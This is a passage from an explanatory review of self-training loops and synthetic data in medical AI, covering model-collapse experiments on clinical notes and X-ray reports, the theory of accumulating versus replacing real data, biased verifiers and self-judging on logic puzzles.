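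The team did run tests that had not guided the training, in mathematics, science and customer service, and reports results level with or above those of leading models. These results are evidence against a broad loss of ability, but they can't show whether the medical gains are real. A medical test was available in *χ-Bench*, a benchmark of long healthcare workflows built by Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at actAVA. The best agent failed about seven in ten cases at the time of the company's announcement, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). *Cura 1T* cites this benchmark and *PhysicianBench*, another hard test in realistic records, but reports no score on either.

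Splitting each benchmark in half before training, and letting the agent read failures from only one half, would also answer much of the question without taking any expert time. If scores rose by 16 points on that half and by 5 on the other, about two-thirds of the gain on the first half would be specific to the questions the agent had seen. Outsiders can't easily run such tests, because actAVA, which sells workflow automation to healthcare organisations, listed no public models on its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026. The paper makes more cautious claims than the company's post, and says that high scores don't establish safety for unsupervised clinical use.

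### Where an hour of expert time does most

actAVA's team gives no hours for its reviews. If approving a plan took two hours and judging the results six, the 12 rounds would have cost 96 hours. If the reviewers only glanced at the scores, they spent far less, but then they could catch little that a rule would miss. This cost grows with the number of rounds, while MINIM's grows with the number of images.

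Outside review is valuable because it doesn't necessarily share the loop's errors. MedGR²'s automated grader could keep giving high scores to a fluent wrong answer, whereas a radiologist who looked at the image could object immediately. But reviewers have to check the right examples. If 1% of a round's new examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has only a 63% chance of seeing a bad one. A random sample of that size may contain no cases of a rare disease, so the reviewer would need to sample those cases separately.

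The objection is that these loops are meant to save expert time. If a clinician graded 125 of the current model's answers in every round, at the lung-scan project's pace, the grading would take about seven hours a round and 83 hours over 12 rounds, the same as all the labelling in that project. The project's labels can be used to train any number of later models, but grades for one model's answers lose much of their value once the model changes.

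## Clinical text and images retrained on model output, with and without filtering

Clinicians rated MINIM's images, and reviewers could revert a round of Cura 1T. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), a team led from the National University of Singapore, tested training without such checks in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. Each model learned from clinical text or images generated by an earlier model. Serious findings vanished within four generations, while the models grew more confident. The team was worried about hospital records, which increasingly contain AI-drafted notes that later models will train on. Their main experiments have no reward model, so they show distribution drift by itself. Filtering can prevent the collapse, but a filtered model tends to converge on the outputs the filter accepts.

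### Four generations without real notes

Generation 0 trains on real records and then generates synthetic ones. Each later generation starts from the same pretrained model and trains only on the previous generation's output, so damage can pass between generations only through the data.

In the largest text experiment, He and colleagues used 216,307 chest X-ray reports and GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By generation 4, 95% of the reports followed one narrow template, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample they analysed.

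They repeated the experiment with 790 general clinical notes:

| Text | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| Synthetic 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
| Synthetic 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
| Synthetic 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
| Synthetic 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average SFT loss per token, so lower is better. A value of 17.5 means the model typically gives the next token of a real note a probability of 1 in 17.5, or 5.7%. At 787, the probability is 0.13%.

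The first synthetic generation lost 29% of the medical terms but only 4% of the distinct words overall, so a count of distinct words would have shown almost no change.

### A vocabulary that grew while the content decayed

With 1,000 records of glaucoma patients and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary grew instead, from 11,195 words to 37,456. But the new words were mostly irrelevant. Terms for the types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent per 1,000 words. Drug names fell by 69.1% and procedure names by 62.9%. The records also lost whole sections that every original contained.

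The generation settings may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues used a repetition penalty for these records but not for the X-ray reports. The penalty makes words less likely once they have appeared, which pushes the model towards unusual words when it has used up the sensible ones. Whatever the cause, monitoring only the variety of the loop's data would have shown a threefold improvement.

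### Normal reports for abnormal X-rays

Training on real images didn't prevent the collapse. He et al. trained R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from X-rays, on 9,781 real chest X-rays paired with reports written by the previous generation of the model. By generation 4, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%.

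The figures for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) contradict each other. In one analysis, detection falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of reports that mention a pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, even though 95.2% of the same generation's reports describe a normal chest. The keyword search may be at fault, because it checked for a negation only in the 30 characters before each finding. In the stock phrase "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" falls outside that range. If so, the search would have counted many normal reports as reports of a collapsed lung. The main result, a near-total loss of variety, doesn't depend on this search.

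Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries, 25 from each of four generations, until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation had written which summary. The numbering is different in this test, because generation 1 trained on real summaries. The physicians changed 57% of generation 1's text, 65% of generation 2's, and an average of 88% in generations 3 and 4. So two rounds of training on synthetic text were enough to make the summaries practically useless. But the summaries weren't good to begin with, since the physicians changed more than half the text even when the model had trained on real ones.

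Synthetic X-rays also drifted. The share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% over four generations, and consolidation and pneumonia became much rarer. In a separate test, adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve a diagnostic model, whereas large gains were reported for MINIM. The generator in these tests used no captions, and no clinician rated its images.

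### Real data, more data, or a filter

He and colleagues tried three remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The first mixed real reports into every generation. The second increased the number of synthetic reports by 5,000 each generation. The third combined 25% real data with a filter. It used a larger GPT-2 model to measure similarity between reports, kept the 75% of synthetic reports closest to real ones, and favoured the least typical half of the real reports.

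The table shows the results after four generations. Before any synthetic training, the model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4.

| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, constant volume | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing volume | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filter | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
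| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

When a quarter of the training data was real, nearly all of the damage to perplexity disappeared, so the model could still predict real reports, but its output had even fewer distinct words than with no real data. Filtering more than doubled the vocabulary, to 93 words, but at least 97% of the starting vocabulary was still missing (the paper gives two counts for it, 3,611 and 6,025 words). The filter selected both synthetic and real reports, so we can't tell from this test which selection helped. Filtering worked better for images, where filtered data with 25% real images came close to the quality of unfiltered data with 50%.

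Adding more synthetic data probably didn't improve the text, but He and colleagues' conclusion that it made the text worse is doubtful. The perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, and the growing dataset kept slightly more words and medical terms.

They suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may have to be real. At 75%, a hospital with 1,000 real notes could add only 333 synthetic ones, which is not much help in a field that turned to synthetic data because it had so few real examples.

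These experiments are harsher than most closed loops because the main condition had no filter and no real data after generation 0. Much of the text work also used GPT-2, but small models don't necessarily exaggerate the problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that larger generative models are more prone to amplify it. Restarting each generation from the pretrained model may also have limited the damage. *SIGMA* (2026) compares this design with one in which each generation starts from the previous one's weights, and describes the second as closer to real practice.

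### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of model collapse, in which a model first loses rare cases and later converges on a narrow range of outputs. The paper attributes this to three errors that compound over generations. First, a finite sample misses some cases. Second, a model may be unable to represent the data's true shape, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate groups of patients. Third, training is imperfect even with unlimited data.

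Sampling error can remove a rare disease from the training data. Suppose one note in 1,000 describes the disease, and each generation of the model writes 1,000 notes to train the next. The chance that none of them describes the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the disease is lost, because later generations have no examples to learn from. Otherwise, its frequency in those notes becomes the starting rate for the next generation. By the fourth generation, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 69%.

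Common cases last much longer than rare ones. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple model that predicts the next word in a given context from n examples. Variety, measured as the expected chance that two randomly drawn words differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. Over four generations, the model loses 0.4% of its variety with 1,000 examples per context and 34% with ten. Training on synthetic data alone always ends with a single word for each context, but this can take many generations.

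So sampling error seems too slow to reduce 12,078 words to 200 in four generations, at least for common phrases. The way the models generate text probably explains much of the drop. He and colleagues sampled the X-ray reports at a "temperature" of 0.7, which raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the real reports use a rare wording 10% of the time and a common one 90%. If every model learned its training data perfectly, the rare wording's share would fall to 4.2% in the first synthetic dataset, then 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.01%. The settings also excluded the least likely words.

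This would explain why adding more reports didn't help. If sampling error were the main problem, growing the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 reports should have cut the accumulated error by more than half, but more samples can't correct a bias that affects every sample. It may also explain the 43-word vocabulary, because when three-quarters of the dataset is template text, low-temperature sampling will mostly reproduce it.

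### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues mostly studied models that train only on the latest generation's output. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, their language model got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, since people usually add new data to what they already have.

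They proved how much this matters for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. With T examples per generation and random noise of variance σ² in the labels, training on real data alone gives an expected error of

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If synthetic data replace the old data, the error after n generations is n × E₁. If they accumulate alongside the real data, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

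which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The noise added in generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error is 1/i².

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but is purely synthetic. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁.

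| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. The smallest, with 9 million parameters, started with a loss of 1.82 on real stories. By the fourth generation, the loss was 2.39 with replacement, 2.18 with a growing synthetic set and 1.74 with accumulation. After ten generations of replacement it reached 2.91, or 9.85 with a sampling temperature of 0.3. Accumulation kept the loss low at both temperatures.

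Rare cases can disappear even when the average error is stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main kinds of variation, but details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated images. The models could still reconstruct glasses in a real photograph. A medical generator might likewise stop writing cases of a rare disease that it could still recognise.

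Accumulation in the regression model also never brings the error below E₁, because synthetic data derived from one fixed batch of real data can't contain more information than that batch (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*). But if new real data arrive in every round, the synthetic data carry over some information from earlier batches and can improve the estimate. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

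Other results concern quantity. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, studied training on synthetic data alone. For estimating an average from data with variance 1, the error is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

where n is the number of real examples and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the synthetic datasets. Doubling the size every round keeps the total below 2/n. If the size grows only in proportion to the round number, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly. Xu and colleagues show that growth has to be faster than linear for a broad class of models, and faster still if the training method is biased. Where each generation mixes the original real data with the latest synthetic data, Seddik and colleagues recommend using considerably less synthetic data than real.

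The dispute isn't fully settled. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale, but also a critique that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic set-ups. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count an error that levels off at 1.64 times its starting value as success, but someone who wants synthetic data to make up for scarcity needs the error to fall.

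### Where a filter leads

The error can fall only if new information enters the loop, and a filter is one way to supply it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a fixed "verifier", which could be a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. In their regression analysis, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts examples close enough to what that estimate predicts.

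Filtering discards examples that are far off because the original model had too little data, which reduces random error. It also shifts the model towards the verifier's belief, which adds bias if that belief is wrong. The reduction in random error can dominate at the start, but as long as the synthetic datasets keep growing, the model eventually converges to the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same belief.

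Suppose the true average of some measurement is 10, and the verifier is centred on 11. The model generates values around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts a value x with probability e^(−(x − 11)²/2). It always accepts 11, accepts 12 about 61% of the time and accepts 13 about 14% of the time. With these numbers, the average of the accepted values lies exactly halfway between the current estimate and 11. If each round has enough samples to ignore random error, two different starting estimates develop like this:

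| Round | Poor start | Error | Good start | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 | 10.91 | 0.91 |
| Eventually | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Both estimates improve at first and then get worse. The poor start ends with a third of its original error, while the good start ends with twice its original error. So a slightly biased verifier helps when real data are very scarce but does harm otherwise. It is best to stop after one or two rounds, but the pass rate keeps rising after that, from 55% when the estimate is exactly right to 71% when it reaches 11. The decline resembles overoptimisation, except that the filtered model settles at the verifier's centre instead of continuing towards higher scores.

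Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Quality collapsed when they retrained without a verifier. With one, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

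The strong verifier, however, had trained on those 60,000 images, so the loop transferred information from a large labelled dataset that the generator hadn't seen. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains levelled off early or reversed. In a second test, on news summaries, performance improved and then stabilised over 15 rounds, but the verifier chose summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. A hospital with few expert labels couldn't build either verifier.

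In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues selected the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because otherwise the easiest digits would have crowded out the rest. A medical loop could set a quota for each diagnosis to avoid the same problem. But within each digit, the verifier still tended to reject styles that were hard to generate, and a quota wouldn't prevent a medical verifier from rejecting unusual presentations of a disease.

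A verifier can also be wrong because its real data are incomplete. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that can't pool their records. If each hospital filters synthetic cases by comparing them with its own patients, it discards realistic cases of diseases it hasn't seen. The researchers prove that this filtering speeds up collapse. Filtering against a reference built from several hospitals' data, without sharing the raw records, reduced the loss of variety. The similarity filter in He and colleagues' clinical study has the same weakness as the single-hospital filters, since their X-ray reports all came from one medical centre.

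The theory assumes a fixed verifier. If a loop retrains its reward model, as MedGR² and J-Zero do, the point it converges toward can change each round.

### Decline with a correct grader

Even a perfect grader doesn't guarantee steady improvement. In *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers varied how many filtered examples a model trains on in each round. One task was to remove noise from images of digits. The reward measured how closely each cleaned image matched the real one, so the grader had no bias to pass on. With a constant number of examples per round, quality rose quickly, levelled off and eventually fell. The final scores were still above those of the original model. (RSIMed's static-pool run declined too, but it repeated RL on a fixed set of tasks, which is a different mechanism.)

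Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. In their theory, the plateau occurs because each update uses a finite batch of examples and so includes some random error, which never shrinks if the batches stay the same size. They prove that with n₀ examples per round, the reward has at least a one-in-four chance of staying c/√n₀ or more below its maximum, for some constant c, no matter how many rounds follow.

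Larger batches in later rounds solve this problem. In the example with the verifier centred on 11, each round halves the distance to the centre, so it also halves any random error from earlier rounds. An error made five rounds before the end shrinks to 1/32 of its size, while one made in the last round doesn't shrink at all, so it makes sense to save most of the data for the end. The optimal schedule here, under the paper's analysis, doubles the number of examples every round.

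They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own solutions to school maths problems, keeping only those with the right final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for the best constant schedule, the largest linear schedule and a doubling schedule they selected.

| Solutions kept per round | Standard problems | One extra condition | Two extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
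| Constant, 25,600 | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Growing linearly | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling from 2,560 | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

Doubling did best on all three sets, but its lead is clear only on the middle one. Yang and colleagues do not describe a decline at constant volume in this experiment like the decline with images.

Requiring more accepted examples each round is practical when a program checks the answers, but soon becomes impractical when a clinician does. If the requirement started at 100 examples and doubled every round, the tenth round would need 51,200. Checking them at 3.3 minutes each, the pace of the lung-scan project, would take 2,816 hours, even if the clinician rejected none.

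## How much a closed loop adds compared with outside supervision

Clinicians can't check tens of thousands of examples per round, so it matters how far a loop can get without them. A model that trains only on its own outputs gains no new facts, but it can learn to use what it already knows more effectively. On logic puzzles, self-training closed about 60% of the gap between one small model's starting accuracy and the accuracy it reached with true labels. Of 22 competition maths problems that another model almost never solved, it made progress on eight to eleven by imitating a stronger model and on at most two by self-training.

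### Why self-training adds no facts

Let W stand for the facts about the world, M for a trained model and Y for everything the model writes. The mutual information I(W; M) measures how much M reveals about W. The model's outputs depend on the world only through the model, so the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, gives

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

A model can't overcome this limit by voting on its outputs, filtering them or retraining on them entirely on its own. Suppose nothing in its training data bears on whether a new drug is safe in pregnancy. The model can write 10,000 notes about the drug and adopt the majority view, but it would still be guessing.

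The theorem's limit applies to the loop as a whole, so neither J-Zero's result nor MedGR²'s contradicts it. J-Zero's policy could learn from its reward model, and MedGR²'s from Gemini, because both of those models had already trained on outside data.

Even so, self-training often raises scores. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "hidden knowledge" that a model has but can't easily bring out. Similarly, the number 2,021 determines its prime factors, 43 and 47, but most people would have to work them out. Practice at factoring can make that work faster and more reliable without adding any information about the number.

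### Sharpening

Language models write one token at a time, so they can miss the answer to which they assign the highest probability. Suppose a model starts a diagnosis with "viral" 60% of the time and "bacterial" 40% of the time. After "viral", it divides its probability equally among six diseases, so each has an overall probability of 10%. After "bacterial", it continues with "meningitis" 90% of the time, so bacterial meningitis has an overall probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it starts with "viral" and gives an answer with an overall probability of only 10%.

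Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that moves a model towards the answers it is most certain about. Finding a model's most likely whole answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it quickly for every model and question. But it is easy to calculate the probability of a given answer, so a model can write many answers, pick the most probable one, and train on it so that next time it gives that answer straight away.

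In tests of the selection step with seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. Training on the picked answers kept much of the benefit.

This requires the good answer to appear in the sample. If the model writes it 2% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will include it. At 0.1%, the chance is only 5%. Huang and colleagues prove that RL with deliberate exploration can reduce this dependence on the starting model. But this method still searches for answers that the model rates highly, so it can't help if the model rates the wrong disease well above the right one. Fu and colleagues' theory of self-rewarding has the same limitation.

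### When checking is easier than answering

Sharpening with a judge relies on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A factual gap is like recognising a name that you couldn't recall. A computational gap occurs when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as with prime factors. An aesthetic gap occurs when, for example, a reader can recognise good prose but can't write it. Diagnosis involves at least the factual and computational gaps.

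The researchers studied the factual gap by inventing 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and training eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

With too little exposure, the models could neither recall facts nor check them. Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. They could often recall and check recent share prices, which many sources report, but did much worse on winning lottery numbers. A rare disease with a handful of published cases may be like the lottery numbers, in which case the model has no hidden knowledge to extract. Self-training should help most with diseases that appear in the training data often enough for the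 model to recognise them but not often enough for it to name them.

Models can also keep accepting outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A judge in a medical loop might likewise keep approving a dose that a new guideline has withdrawn, unless its training data explicitly mark the old dose as wrong.

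The gap can also be negative, and bigger models aren't necessarily better at judging their own work. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports how much models' answers to school maths problems improve when the models filter them by their own verdicts. With three ways of checking combined, the improvement for the Qwen-1.5 family rose from −1.4% for the smallest model to 9.1% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to −5.6% at 14 billion and was −2.0% at 32 billion.

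### Learnable information gain

If a loop can't create facts, it needs some other measure of whether a new round of data is worth training on. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that each round has to contain more structure that the model can learn. They define this using the best description of the data X by any model P within fixed limits on size and computing time. The best model P* minimises

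|P| + average of log(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the model's own description. The learnable information is |P*|, and the second term is whatever still looks random to that model.

A thousand copies of one normal X-ray report contain little learnable information and little randomness. Random laboratory values paired with random diagnoses contain a lot of randomness but little learnable information. Cases in which symptoms depend on diseases in consistent but complicated ways contain a lot of learnable information.

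Liu and colleagues want the learnable information in a loop to keep growing, which they seek by having the generator and judge improve along with the policy, increasing the model's size or thinking time, and having the system look for outside material suited to its current abilities. In a small experiment with coding tasks like those of Absolute Zero, their estimate of learnable information fluctuated between rounds instead of rising steadily.

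The measure doesn't account for whether the data is true. If a generator consistently attached the wrong disease to each set of symptoms, its cases would have just as much structure to learn. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information isn't always useful and that few researchers have validated the measure. They also suspect that healthcare tasks may have an inverse gap, where checking an answer is harder than producing it. For example, a doctor can write a treatment plan in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether it was right.

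A later experiment turned the idea into a warning signal. After each round, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, train a small language model on the previous round's questions and answers. The gain for round t is

Cₜ = (average loss on round t's data) − (average loss on round t − 1's data)

with both losses taken from that small model. If the new data are as easy to predict as the old, the gain is zero.

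Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. Four common signals, including reward variance and text variety, fluctuated without giving any warning. They recommend stopping once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. That rule would have ended this run at about its peak.

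The signal can miss drift, and it can also count errors as gains. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence of the new data from the old plus the change in entropy, or randomness. If the divergence is 0.4 but entropy falls by 0.4, the gain is zero even though the loop has drifted. New errors are hard to predict, so they would count as a gain. The synthetic glaucoma records in the study by He and colleagues, which filled up with irrelevant words, might have scored well. Wang and colleagues also give more weight to unusual examples during training, which could amplify such errors.

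### What search, computation and anchors change

The data-processing inequality does not account for limits on computing power. An observer with unlimited time could extract everything a model implies, so further computation would add nothing. Real models have limited time, so further computation can produce something useful. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find it just by reading the rules. Search can find better moves, and training can then help a model find them faster.

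A generator can set problems that it couldn't solve. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which it knows because it chose them. Liu and colleagues use functions like this, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to show that the same model can set questions reliably but solve them poorly.

The medical equivalent is to choose a disease, then write a case of a patient who has it. Multiplication always gives the right product, but the generator can be wrong about how the disease presents. If it has wrongly learned that Wilson's disease never affects the liver, its cases will be consistent with their answer key but will teach the policy something false. More search won't reveal the mistake, because how the disease presents depends on patients' bodies, not on rules the model can apply.

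An anchor such as a document, a biopsy result or a clinician's verdict contains information that the model may lack, so the inequality no longer limits the system to what it knew at the start. RSIMed's self-written tasks trained the policy at least as well as tasks from stronger teachers, but its generator worked from medical literature. A program that runs code is a weaker anchor because it gives correct answers about the code but adds no facts about patients.

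### Four closed loops on Knights and Knaves

The theory doesn't give the size of the benefit. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study, measured it by comparing closed loops with training on true labels. The main test was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, if Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight couldn't truthfully call herself one. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben is a knight.

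Knights-and-knaves puzzles should suit self-training because their solutions are easier to check than to find. Two people allow four combinations of knights and knaves, and eight people allow 256, but checking one combination takes only a pass through the statements. Each puzzle also has exactly one solution, which a program can compare with the model's answer.

Google's Gemma 3 both solved the puzzles and judged the solutions. In the simplest loop, it wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. The loop labelled an answer right or wrong if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers labelled right to those labelled wrong.

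Three other loops built on this. One had the model use its own criticism to revise answers it had rejected, then trained it on pairs of a rejected answer and the revision it accepted. Another ran the simple loop three times. The last used a curriculum, starting with puzzles about two or three people and moving on to four or five. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model.

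| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Simple loop | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Simple loop, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Curriculum with true labels | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
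| Own labels first, then true labels | 80.8 | 60.9 | 29.8 | 53.3 |

The closed loop achieved about 62% of the gain from true labels, both in single rounds and in curricula. This is probably an overestimate, because it uses the best results from the four thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried for the judge's verdicts. In the second stage of the curriculum, accuracy ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on the threshold, and finding the best one requires labelled puzzles.

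The last row is the most encouraging for a field with few labels. The model labelled the easy puzzles itself and received true labels only for the harder ones, yet it did as well as the model given true labels throughout. The reverse order worked much worse. True labels in the first stage brought the model to 46.6%, and its own labels in the second stage raised that only to 48.0% at best. If the result holds in medicine, a hospital might do better to save its experts for the harder cases.

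### How good the judge has to be

In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. If its verdicts are independent, then in pairs with one right and one wrong answer, it would accept only the right one 30% of the time and only the wrong one 20% of the time. It trains on the pairs where it accepts only one answer, so about 60% of these would be in the correct order. After one round, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which raises that figure to 88%.

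For the 1-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 52% before training, barely above chance. The model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best of four thresholds and fell at the other three. With true labels, it rose to 12.5%. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a loop needs some minimum judging ability to start working.

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. The remaining gap could be noise. However, the true-label model had only one round of training, and no 12-billion-parameter run combined true labels with revision or a curriculum. A second stage of true labels added almost seven points to the smaller model, so it might have widened the gap for the larger one.

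The results also depend on the model family. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own labels and to 30.6% with true ones, so the closed loop achieved only about a sixth of the gain from true labels.

### Harder puzzles and other subjects

In the simple loop, the model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but its skill carried over to longer puzzles of the same kind, with accuracy on six to eight people rising from 10.3% to 17.5%. True labels had a larger effect on these longer puzzles too, with accuracy of 28.2% for the full curriculum and 20.6% for the closed version.

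Most of this looks like sharpening, meaning that the model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Over three rounds of the simple loop, the share of puzzles that the 4-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. There was still a lot to gain by sharpening, since a perfect judge could have picked a right answer from the 32 attempts for 78% of the puzzles.

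True labels may work the same way. In this study, they only marked the model's own answers as right or wrong, and the model never saw a better solution. Qi and colleagues don't report the 32-attempt score for training with true labels, so the advantage of these labels could come entirely from more accurate selection.

Gains were smaller when the models trained on 20,000 examples from a broad collection of maths and science questions. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after the simple loop:

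| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

Doubling the data to 40,000 examples lowered Gemma's scores on the last two tests. The experiment included no comparison with true labels because many of the training questions have no answer that a program can check.

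Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge couldn't distinguish plausible from correct reasoning on open-ended questions. But Gemma's verdicts were 81% to 89% accurate on a sample of MATH problems, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. Self-training still helped much more on the puzzles, so a judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a loop will improve the model. The accuracy on MATH is high partly because Gemma solves about three-quarters of such problems, which means a judge that accepted every answer would already be about 75% accurate. The model also had less room to improve at maths, since it already solved 94% of the MATH500 problems within 32 attempts.

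### A frozen model that appears to learn

When a model goes from no right answers on a problem to one, it may seem to have gained a new ability. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested this interpretation by evaluating Qwen3-8B twice with no training in between. They used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, and drew 128 answers to each problem in each evaluation. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation, but it solved seven of those at least once in the second. By a measure that other researchers use, it would have learned 28% of the problems beyond its reach, even though it hadn't changed.

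Chance easily makes problems appear newly solved. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. About a quarter of such problems would therefore appear newly solved. Requiring two right answers removed all seven cases, but that was partly luck too. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of untrained models, the false rate averaged 17.6% when one right answer was enough and 5.8% when two were required.

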